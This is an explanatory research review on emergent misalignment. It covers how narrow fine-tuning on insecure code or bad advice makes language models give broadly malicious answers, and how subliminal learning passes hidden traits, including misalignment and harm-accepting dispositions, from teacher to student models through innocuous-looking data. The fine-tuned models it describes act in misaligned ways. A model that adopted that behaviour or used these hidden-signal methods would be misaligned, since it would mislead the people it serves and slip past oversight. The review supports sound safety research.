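The format of the training data, apart from its content, has a large effect on misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote datasets without changing their content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into coding tasks and insecure code into advice about coding. This cut the misalignment rate in every case, by 52.5% on average. They also used each model's activations before fine-tuning to measure the distance between 822 test prompts and the training data. The fine-tuned models tended to give more malicious answers to prompts closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation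 between distance and malice of −0.73. The correlation is probably weaker for single prompts, because the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation.

Implied intent also matters, as the security-class control shows, but broad misalignment can occur without bad intent. Zhang and colleagues built two datasets from a chemistry forum, pairing the same questions with the most upvoted answers in one and the most downvoted answers in the other. Most people who wrote the downvoted answers presumably meant to help. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. Part of the effect therefore comes from fine-tuning on any narrow dataset, and bad content adds to it.

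More varied training data makes the effect stronger. Betley and colleagues trained some models on 500 different insecure-code examples instead of 6,000, repeating them to keep the number of training steps the same. These models were less misaligned. A plausible explanation, which this comparison doesn't test, is that a model can lower its loss on a few examples by memorising them, whereas 6,000 different tasks have little in common except the assistant's behaviour.

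The share of bad examples has a less obvious effect. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixture, with at least three training runs per proportion. On the standard questions, even models trained on 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. A little benign data seemed to solve the problem. Then the team added an instruction to write each answer as a Python string, which made the questions look like the training tasks:

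| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, standard questions | GPT-4o, with coding instruction | GPT-4.1, standard questions | GPT-4.1, with coding instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Raising the share of insecure code in GPT-4o's fine-tuning data from 20% to 90% hardly changed its rate of misalignment, and some misalignment appeared at only 5%. On individual questions, the rate sometimes peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Training extra models at three of the proportions ruled out chance as the cause of this pattern.

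The cue can be a subject as well as a format. In another dataset, 20% of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on it gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead. Mixing in good data therefore narrows the situations in which the behaviour appears but doesn't reliably remove it. Adding good data afterwards has the same weakness. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 benign conversations behaved well on the standard questions, but code-related cues still brought out misaligned answers. That qualifies the OpenAI study's finding that a small amount of benign fine-tuning can reverse the misalignment.

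Evidence on whether larger models change more is mixed. Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI and worked on the insecure-code experiment, argued in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that stronger models are more vulnerable. The higher rates for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-4o in the table fit that claim. But Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size across eight open-weight models, and the warmth effect appeared in models from 8 billion weights up to GPT-4o. Comparisons between OpenAI's models and open ones are also hard to interpret, because outside researchers fine-tune OpenAI's models through a company service whose settings are partly hidden. GPT-4o's large shifts may be due as much to those settings as to its size.

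## What explains the spread from narrow data to broad behaviour?

Researchers still disagree about why a model fine-tuned on insecure code also gives malicious answers to unrelated questions, when it could have learned only to write insecure code. Domingues and colleagues call the question open. Three explanations have the most support. In the persona selection account, training changes which character the model portrays. In the similarity account, a new behaviour carries over to prompts that the model represents much like the training prompts. In the ease-of-learning account, a broad change takes a smaller adjustment to the weights than a narrow one. These explanations overlap, but they predict different results when an experimenter changes the stated purpose of the data, the format of the prompts, or the part of the network that learns.

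### Persona selection

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give Anthropic's version of the first explanation. Pretraining text has a vast number of authors and characters, and a network that predicts it well has to represent what each of them would write next. Post-training then singles out and refines one character, the Assistant. In the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, pretraining supplies a probability for each possible Assistant. Each training example then raises the probability of the characters who would have given that response and lowers the probability of the others. For a character c, a prompt x and a response y, Bayes' rule gives the update:

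$$P(c \mid x, y) = \frac{P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)}{\sum_{c'} P(y \mid x, c')\,P(c')}$$

Suppose there are only two candidate characters, a helpful assistant with a probability of 99% and a saboteur with 1%. A user asks for ordinary code, and the response contains a security hole. If the helpful assistant would write such a response 2% of the time and the saboteur 80%, the saboteur's probability rises to 0.008/(0.008 + 0.0198), or 29%. A second such example raises it to 94%. Suppose instead that the user asks for vulnerable code to use in a security class. Both characters would supply it equally often, say 90% of the time, so the saboteur's probability stays at 1% however many examples follow. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why stating an innocent purpose prevented most of the broad misalignment in the insecure-code experiment.

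The arithmetic can't be taken literally, because after 6,000 examples the saboteur's probability would be almost exactly 1, yet the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only about 20% of the time. Marks and colleagues allow for several characters at once, including a sarcastic one, in a mixture that shifts with the conversation. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because it no longer implies a particular rate of misaligned answers.

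In the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, a critic argued that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm. If the example included a careless programmer with a starting probability of 9%, who left security holes as often as the saboteur, training would rule out the helpful assistant and leave the careless programmer at 90% and the saboteur at 10%, so the model should stay mostly benign. A co-author of the post replied that the flaws in the dataset look deliberate. The critic answered that real programmers make many of the same mistakes, but conceded that the bird-name experiment is harder to explain away, since people who use outdated names for birds mostly lived in the past. The exchange shows that the theory lacks a way to measure the starting probabilities before anyone sees the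 result.

Persona selection is most convincing where the training data contains no example of the behaviour that appears. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although that training included no German responses. The harmless facts that match Hitler's biography are a similar case. An account in which models only extend demonstrated answers to similar prompts can't explain these results, because neither training set demonstrated the behaviour.

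The network's internal activations also provide evidence. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The researchers trained it on the base model underlying GPT-4o because they hypothesized that the important features form in pretraining. One feature became much more active after fine-tuning on incorrect answers than after fine-tuning on correct ones. In pretraining text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal or a fictional villain. Adding this feature's direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned responses, some incoherent. Subtracting it from fine-tuned models reduced misalignment, almost completely after training on insecure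 code but less so after training on bad legal information.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of analysis on four open-weight models. Fine-tuning strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. But Vetter and colleagues conclude that relevant subject matter is not enough to cause emergent misalignment, and that the structure of the responses or machine-written phrasing is also important. If a dataset acted only through the character it implies, these surface properties should matter little.

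*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason to look at surface properties. A few aligned examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, much as OpenAI had reported recovery after 120 examples of secure code. The cause was a difference in response length. After the researchers matched the lengths, the models went back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour as the training data changed. The mismatch was in the researchers' own realignment data, so it doesn't overturn OpenAI's result, but it shows how easily the effect of a property like length can be mistaken for a change of character.

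### Similarity to the training data

Li and colleagues reject the language of personas and treat emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation. Their measure uses only the model as it was before fine-tuning. They run it on the n training prompts, record the activation h(x_i) at the last token of each, and average these into a centre point μ. The distance of a test prompt x from the training data is then

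$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{h(x)\cdot\mu}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert\mu\rVert}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, so the distance is 0 when the two activations point the same way. If μ = (4, 3), a test prompt at (3, 4) has a distance of 0.04 and one at (0, 5) has a distance of 0.4. As the previous section described, fine-tuned models gave more malicious answers to nearer prompts. The same models showed almost no such trend before fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.07), so the trend isn't simply due to nearer prompts inviting malicious answers. Nearer prompts tended to be more open-ended when the training data consisted of advice, but there was no strong link for insecure code, so open-endedness can't account for the trend there.

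Li and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning resembles giving the model an evil character. They made four models behave maliciously in two other ways, by instructing them to be evil and by including eight examples of evil answers in the prompt. The average correlation between distance and malice was −0.75 when the same models were fine-tuned on insecure code, −0.08 with the instruction, and +0.43 with the examples. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not install a general evil persona.

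The contrast is less clear in individual models than in the averages. With the instruction, the correlation was +0.69 for one model and −0.66 for another, about as strong as in the second model's fine-tuned version. Marks and colleagues say the Assistant need not be one consistent character across contexts, so uneven misbehaviour is compatible with their view, though it contradicts the simpler idea that fine-tuning switches a model from good to evil.

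A second experiment is harder to reconcile with a single misaligned character. Soligo and colleagues had found that models trained on different bad datasets share nearly the same misalignment direction in their activations, computed much like a persona vector. Li and colleagues confirmed this for datasets in similar formats. In an Olmo model, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the directions from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. When they removed the medical model's own direction from its activations, its misalignment rate fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. When they removed the insecure-code direction instead, the rate rose to 15.3%.

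In the similarity account, distance depends only on the prompts, so a set of medical questions has the same centre whether the answers are good or bad. The account can therefore predict where a change will show up but not what the change will be. The two chemistry-forum datasets had identical questions, yet the downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the upvoted ones. The explanation must also include something about the answers, and one candidate is the character they imply.

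Distance also hardly predicted the effects of tiny changes to a prompt. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question changed the malice of the answers by more than 50 points out of 100. A direction that Li and colleagues fitted to the malice scores of fine-tuned models predicted these changes better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. But fitting the direction requires the fine-tuned model's scores, so unlike distance, it can't predict malice from the data alone.

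### Ease of learning

The third explanation is that training reaches a general solution more easily than a narrow one. Many settings of the weights fit a narrow dataset, and gradient descent tends to find one close to where it started. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues compared a solution that is misaligned in general with one that is misaligned only on the training subject. According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo's team found the general solution much easier to reach, judging by its efficiency and stability. An efficient solution lowers the loss a lot for a small change in the weights, and a stable one keeps the loss low when the weights are disturbed.

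A model with two weights shows why this could happen. Let w_g control a general tendency to give bad advice and w_m a tendency specific to medicine, and let a be the strength with which the network already represents the general tendency. The badness of medical advice is a·w_g + w_m, and on every other subject it is a·w_g. Both weights start at zero, and training pushes the badness of medical advice to 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights achieve this, but gradient descent reaches the one with the smallest total change:

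$$w_g = \frac{a}{a^2+1}, \qquad w_m = \frac{1}{a^2+1}, \qquad \text{badness elsewhere} = \frac{a^2}{a^2+1}$$

If a = 1, half of the bad behaviour spreads to other subjects. If a = 3, 90% of it does, and the weight change has length 0.32, compared with 1 for the purely narrow solution. Adding good answers on other subjects to the training data would force w_g back to 0 and leave only the narrow tendency. This model involves no reasoning about authors, and its training data covers only medicine. The spread comes entirely from a general representation that existed before fine-tuning.

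A commenter on the persona selection post suggested that the character a model adopts may depend on both how common that character is in the pretraining data and how few steps of gradient descent it takes to reach it. On that view, the generally malicious character is the nearest common one that would have produced the narrow data.

Overlapping features, as in the theory behind the 4chan experiment, can also produce the same result. An increase of s along feature i raises the reading of feature j by s(v_i · v_j), so with an overlap of 0.3, feature j rises by 30% of that increase. A 2026 study by Minegishi and colleagues applies this to emergent misalignment. According to Zhang and colleagues, the study found that training data shares a geometric space with the harmful direction and pushes the model's output towards it.

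The best evidence for ease of learning comes from training only some of a network's weights. Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on the same bad advice but let only three consecutive layers change. On the bell-curve scale from the previous section, the slope relating unsafe home-repair advice to unsafe medical advice was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. In some models, training only the first layers produced a steeper slope than training the whole network. The last layers gave a lower slope than the first layers in all ten pairs of subjects tested for unsafe advice.

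The data was the same in both cases, so it gave the same evidence about the Assistant's character. Neither Bayesian updating on that evidence nor distance from the training prompts explains why it would matter which layers learn. An explanation based on the available weight changes could, although nobody predicted the direction of the effect in advance. The result doesn't hold for sycophancy.

Zhang and colleagues' failed search for a better solution supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. When they varied the learning-rate schedule, some runs looked up to 17 points safer on 24 test questions than others that had a higher training loss. With more than 200 questions, the largest gap shrank to between 2 and 5 points. If a narrow solution exists for this dataset, ordinary changes to the schedule don't find it.

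### Evidence that fits every account

Much of the evidence for a mechanism shows only that the spread depends on structure the network had before fine-tuning, which all three explanations assume. Zhang and colleagues, for example, recorded a model's activations on test prompts before any narrow training and measured how far each extended along 150 random directions. They used these measurements in a simple regression to predict how well-behaved the model's answers would be after fine-tuning. They report that the regression explained 22% to 52% of the variation between prompts, and that its typical error was 3 to 7.5 points smaller than that from always guessing the average.

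The similarity account predicts something like this, but so does persona selection, because some questions give a malicious character more opportunity than others. Activations from the pretrained model worked as well as those from the instruction-tuned one. Between 48% and 78% of the variation remained unexplained. Zhang and colleagues point out that the training data must account for some of it, since different datasets misalign the same model on different questions.

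Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the parts of the network responsible. They fine-tuned a model with 3 billion weights separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each version, they calculated a misalignment direction and ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one's output moved the original model along it. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model while it was writing:

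| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned responses | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports recommendations | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers, so the effect is specific to the selected heads. Outputs of the three shared heads in one version could also partly replace those in another. But the versions could share heads because the datasets select the same character, because their prompts have similar representations, or because they all exploit the same easy change. All three datasets consist of advice, and Li and colleagues also found shared directions among advice datasets. A version trained on insecure code would have been a better test. The percentages come from only nine prompts, with 16 responses to each, and one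 training run per dataset.

Evidence for a more detailed persona theory is similarly ambiguous. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that a shared default persona influences a model under every system prompt (the instruction that sets up a conversation). Training under a prompt close to the default should then affect behaviour under every prompt, while training under an unusual role should affect behaviour only in that role. They trained two models on four behaviours, such as flattering the user or constantly mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts each. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's average activation from its default. The farther a prompt moved it, the more the behaviour learned under that prompt stayed confined to it, with an average correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

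Zhao and colleagues call these average activations persona vectors, but they measure distance as one minus a cosine similarity, as Li and colleagues do. The correlation is therefore equally good evidence for the similarity account. Zhao and colleagues also reduced the distance by using ordinary web text to train a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it did under the default one. Sycophancy that the model later learned under the playful prompt spread much more widely to other prompts. The gap between its rate under the playful prompt and its average rate under the others fell from 26.0 points to 5.6. This shows that closeness to the default causes the spread, but it doesn't settle whether closeness means a shared character or just a shared representation.

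### Removing and adding a persona subspace

The most direct test so far intervenes on a persona representation found before the model is trained on any bad data. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process identical responses under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because only the prompts differed, the differences in activations reflected who the speaker was supposed to be. The main directions of these differences form a small subspace. Subspaces calculated separately for four unrelated subjects, including code, overlapped 657 times as much as random subspaces would.

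Let U be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. Removing the subspace from an activation h means subtracting the part of h that lies inside it:

$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

Nadaf removed the subspace at every step while fine-tuning the model on bad advice. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, but removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Nadaf then added the subspace to the original model, which had not been trained on bad advice. As the strength increased, misalignment rose from 0.0% to 5.6%, 19.8% and then 45.4%, while at least 98% of responses remained coherent. Adding a random direction of the same size had no effect.

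Together these results show that the subspace existed before the fine-tuning, that this misalignment did not form without it, and that activating it is enough to produce misalignment. They rule out the idea that broad misalignment is only damage to the model's safety training, and they support persona selection with causal evidence, not just correlations. But the two-weight model above also needs a general representation that exists in advance, and removing that representation would stop the spread in that model too.

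Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice itself, as its success at the narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0.000 on Nadaf's measure. In the two-weight model, by contrast, the medical tendency could still grow if the general one were deleted. The intervention may therefore have removed the ability to portray any reckless adviser, but Nadaf did not run a test that could determine whether it had. When he removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering, misalignment fell by just 36%, so other mechanisms may also produce the behaviour once the model has been trained.

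Applying the same removal to the weight gradients, the adjustments computed during training, barely changed the misalignment rate, which was 26.6% with the removal and 26.7% without it. An obvious explanation is that weight changes in other directions can still activate the subspace. The two experiments also trained different parts of the network, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of moving from activations to weights. Still, the result counts against the simple geometric explanation that bad data directly shifts the weights along a "bad persona" direction. Nadaf also tested whether the loss is unusually flat along the persona directions, which would let training move the model along them with little increase in loss. The loss was about seven times as steeply curved along them as along random directions.

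Two further experiments tried to separate inference about a character from a side effect of optimisation. One kept the amount of bad data fixed and spread it over four subjects. If the model infers an author, bad behaviour in several fields should be stronger evidence of a bad author. The four-subject mixture shifted the model's preferences towards misaligned answers by more than the sum of the shifts from training on each part separately. However, the extra shift was only about a tenth of the total, and the rate of misaligned responses was not reliably higher than with one subject. Ease of learning would also produce a larger shift. In the two-weight model, training on n subjects makes the badness outside those subjects na²/(na² + 1), which for a = 1 rises from 50% with one subject to 80% with four.

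The other experiment also tested the effect of the code's stated purpose, where persona selection makes its most distinctive prediction. Nadaf compared the first training step on insecure code with the first step on the same code framed as educational. The insecure version pushed the model's preferences further towards misaligned answers on 69% of 75 groups of test prompts, but the average difference was only about 7% of the push that both versions shared. A first step on harmless chat data pushed them further in that direction than either version did. After 375 steps, 1.8% to 5.2% of responses were misaligned in the models trained on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% in those trained on the educational version. The educational framing that protected GPT-4o did not visibly protect this smaller model, though its misalignment rates were close to those that harmless fine-tuning can produce.

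## Can training data pass on a trait it never mentions?

A careful reader of the insecure code or the facts about Hitler could work out what the data implied. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher model can also pass a trait to its student through data where a reader would find no sign of the trait, such as lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

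### The number experiment

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reran the experiment with the original code. It has five steps:

1. A system prompt gives one copy of a model, the teacher, a preference, for instance by telling it that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues 30,000 short number sequences, adding up to ten numbers to each.
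3. A filter discards anything that is not a correctly formatted list of numbers, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the remaining completions.
4. A fresh copy of the same model, the student, trains on these completions by supervised fine-tuning, without the system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

A control student goes through the same training on numbers from a teacher with no special preference.

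The effect can be large. With the 7-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, a teacher that favoured Donald Trump produced a student that named Trump in about 78% of its answers to questions about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. Harmful traits transfer too. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a teacher with a malicious system prompt wrote restricted data on an unrelated task. After training on 40,000 examples, the student gave unsafe answers to 33.7% of test prompts, compared with 2.0% for the control. Human judges put the rates at 38.0% and 3.3%.

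Inspecting the numbers reveals almost nothing about the teacher's trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues compared a panda-loving teacher with a control teacher and found that both favoured numbers with consecutive digits, such as 123 and 678. A classifier trained to tell the two teachers' sequences apart had an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

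Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same weights. According to the summary in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a small enough step of imitation, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own loss.

The proof is short. Suppose the teacher gets its trait from one small step of training on some loss L_T, such as one that falls when the model names owls. The step changes its weights by Δ_T, which points straight down the slope of L_T. Let J be the matrix of how much each output on the student's training prompts changes when each weight changes. To first order, the teacher's outputs on those prompts have shifted by JΔ_T. The student then takes one step, with learning rate η, to shrink the squared gap between its outputs and the teacher's:

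$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T, \qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points against the teacher's, whatever the prompts are about. So, to first order, the step can't raise the student's owl loss.

Suppose a model has two weights. Owl training moves the teacher by (1, 2), and on number prompts the output rises by 3 for each unit of the first weight and by 1 for each unit of the second. The teacher's output on number prompts has shifted by 3×1 + 1×2 = 5. With η = 0.1, the student moves by 0.1 × 5 × (3, 1) = (1.5, 0.5). This move has a positive component along the teacher's, though its direction is different, and the student saw nothing about owls.

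A student with different starting weights has a different J, and its outputs already differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to owls, so the product need not be positive. The theorem doesn't rule out transfer in that case. It also allows a step with no movement in the teacher's direction. It covers only one small step, whereas real students take thousands and usually see sampled tokens instead of the teacher's exact outputs. It therefore explains why transfer is possible but not how strong it will be.

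### What carries the signal

Some positions in a number sequence matter much more than others for passing on a trait. Suppose that, after the same digits, a teacher that loves owls would most likely write 7 next, and a teacher that loves dolphins would most likely write 3. Schrodi and colleagues call such a position a divergence token. In their number experiments, leaving these positions out of the student's loss largely suppressed the transfer of the trait.

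Zur and colleagues had proposed that certain numbers are entangled with certain animals, so that raising the probability of "087" also raises the probability of "owl". Schrodi and colleagues found that preferences still transferred when the student trained only on numbers without such links.

The order of the numbers seems to matter more in some models than in others. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its responses, transfer in GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number came first in a response. Students trained on these sequences acquired 40% to 92% of the usual preference in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models with 1 billion weights.

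Divergence tokens locate the signal in the data, but they don't explain how a preference for certain digits becomes a preference for an animal. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how the system prompt shifts the teacher's average activation and how fine-tuning shifts the student's. The teacher's shift is a direction much like a persona vector. Over training, the student's shift aligned more and more closely with it, while for control students the cosine similarity stayed near 0.1.

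Interventions on both the teacher and the student suggest that this direction helps cause the transfer. When Blank and colleagues removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait. When they replaced the teacher's system prompt with the direction, the trait transferred. Resetting a trained student's activations along its own learned direction removed more than half of the behaviour.

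This account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B, the more often steering made the model name an animal, the more often students named it after training on numbers (correlation 0.75). Neither steering nor subliminal learning ever made a model name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. Students also learned random directions, which have no behavioural meaning. A direction therefore seems to transfer whatever its meaning, but a trait appears only if the model already associates it with that direction.

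### Why it takes so many examples

No single number sequence does much. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, scored each response r to a prompt p by how much more likely the biased system prompt makes it than K neutral ones do:

$$G(p, r) = \log P(r \mid s_{\text{biased}}, p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(r \mid s_k^{\text{neutral}}, p)$$

A sequence that the owl prompt makes 5% more likely scores about 0.05. The average score of a biased teacher's output can't be negative, because the teacher produces more of the sequences its prompt makes likelier. Over many examples, these small pushes grow faster than the random errors, which partly cancel. If each example moves the student 0.05 units towards the trait on average, with a random error of 1, then after 100 examples the total push is 5 and the typical error is 10. After 10,000 examples,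 the push is 500 and the typical error is 100.

In the experiments, a single example's score hardly predicted its immediate effect, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. Over 200 training steps, the correlation between score and movement was 0.77 to 0.85. Comparing these figures exaggerates the change because the later ones come from ten group averages and the earlier ones from 1,000 single examples, and averaging removes noise. Better evidence comes from a penalty that kept the student from drifting along the trait direction. When the teacher was misaligned, the penalty cut the student's rate of malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45%.

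In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked whether small datasets lack information about the teacher's trait or only contain too much noise. They gave the teacher its trait with a known steering vector, then trained a student to learn a vector from the teacher's number sequences. Some students trained on the tokens the teacher had sampled, as in ordinary distillation, and others on the teacher's full probabilities for every possible next token. Students given full probabilities recovered the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred sequences, while those given sampled tokens remained well short of it even after tens of thousands, so the main obstacle is sampling noise.

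Their explanation starts from the same distortion as in the theorem, where the student's first step is JᵀJΔ_T instead of Δ_T. Components of the trait that strongly affect the numbers come back quickly, and the rest come back slowly. If a component affects the numbers with strength λ, k steps recover this share of it:

$$1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^k$$

Ten steps recover 65% of a component when ηλ = 0.1, but only 1% when ηλ = 0.001, where reaching 63% takes 1,000 steps. Training on sampled tokens adds an error that grows as the weak components are recovered. At full recovery, the error is roughly 1/√(λN) for N training tokens, so it is largest for the weakest components, and halving it takes four times as much data.

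Only independent samples reduce this error. Dong and colleagues kept the training set at 60,000 rows and varied how many were unique. The trait became stronger as the share of unique rows grew.

### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) challenged the importance of the effect in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They trained students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher at different LoRA ranks. The original Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of answers, while the students named them in 1.0% at rank 2, 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. It disappeared under full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only under low-rank training.

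The system prompt also mattered. The rank-32 student was trained with Qwen's default system prompt, and when Nief and colleagues tested it with an empty one, its rate fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. For cats and eagles, activating the LoRA weights only at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt recovered most of the preference. Nief and colleagues suggest that a student can fit the numbers either by learning their frequencies directly or by acquiring the preference that produced them, and that the LoRA settings help determine which it does.

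Several later experiments contradict the claim about rank. The forum post *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* reports transfer at all LoRA ranks and under full fine-tuning, given a suitable learning rate and enough data. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the best learning rate depends on the rank, so comparing ranks at a single learning rate could produce a peak caused only by the tuning. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the average gain in the log-probability of the teacher's trait fell only from 3.87 at rank 8 to 3.42 at rank 256, and all 12 students gained at each rank. That study used a different Qwen model and a more sensitive measure than the share of answers, which may explain part of the disagreement.

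Blank and colleagues concluded that transfer needs an adaptive optimiser, which rescales the update of each weight, because a few LoRA weights with very large gradients otherwise drown out the signal. Tang and colleagues later found transfer in a Pythia model with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, but only at a much higher learning rate.

Transfer therefore does not require LoRA. But some of these experiments used settings chosen because they transferred the trait most strongly, so they show that transfer can happen at any rank, not that it usually does. Nief and colleagues' finding about the system prompt holds up better, and the effect they found makes a trait easy to miss in testing.

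### Teachers and students with different starting weights

Cloud and colleagues found little transfer between different models, which fits the theorem. Tang and colleagues tested what a teacher and student need to share by varying one property at a time. They used Pythia models with 160 million weights and had to retrain two of them, because the public versions that were supposed to have different starting weights had the same ones. The table shows the share of students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and those students' median gain.

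| Teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer doesn't require shared starting weights, since even in the bottom row far more students beat every control than expected by chance. But it is much weaker without them, and the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability. When students trained on the teacher's full probabilities instead of sampled numbers, pairs of the same model had no consistent advantage.

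The ability to pass on a trait and the ability to acquire one also develop separately. Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students from 13 points in pretraining. Numbers from a teacher at step 85,000 had more effect on later students than on a student from step 85,000. The strength of transfer was roughly the teacher's ability to pass on the trait times the student's ability to acquire it, with a correction for how close the two points were. This formula explained 95% to 98% of the variation in the Pythia models. Weak transfer between two copies of one model therefore doesn't show that the model is harmless as a teacher.

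Traits may pass between models more easily through ordinary language than through numbers, because models trained on human text learn similar meanings for the same words. The forum post *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports, with some caveats, that positive feeling towards Catholicism, New York City or Stalin can transfer across model families through normal-looking text.

### Imprinting through correct answers

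Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, studied this question using ordinary distillation on correct answers instead of number lists. They trained two teachers with opposite dispositions from Qwen3-32B, using 22 first-person scenarios in which someone must decide whether to accept a risk of harm. One teacher learned the harm-accepting ending of each scenario, and the other learned the harm-avoiding ending.

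The main measure was the share of scenarios in ManagerBench in which the model avoided harm. In each scenario, the model runs an operation and must choose between meeting its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. Qwen3-32B scored 50.6%, the harm-accepting teacher 24.9% and the harm-avoiding teacher 56.3%. All three scored about 74% on a broad knowledge test.

The teachers then answered 16,364 science and mathematics questions with step-by-step reasoning. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once, so the students all trained on correct solutions to the same questions. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals. The students were Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model from the teacher's family, and two models from other developers, Ministral-8B and Granite-4.1-8B.

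All three students improved on the knowledge test and shifted towards their teacher's disposition. For the two students with the largest gaps, Tang and Yen then left the two teachers' divergence tokens out of the loss. These tokens made up only about 2% of positions and were often ordinary words such as "how", "rather" or "outcome". As a control, they left out the same number of random positions.

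| Student | Positions left out | Harm avoidance, harm-avoiding teacher | Harm avoidance, harm-accepting teacher | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 58.1% | 31.0% | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Divergence tokens | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Random | 53.6% | 27.5% | 26.1 |
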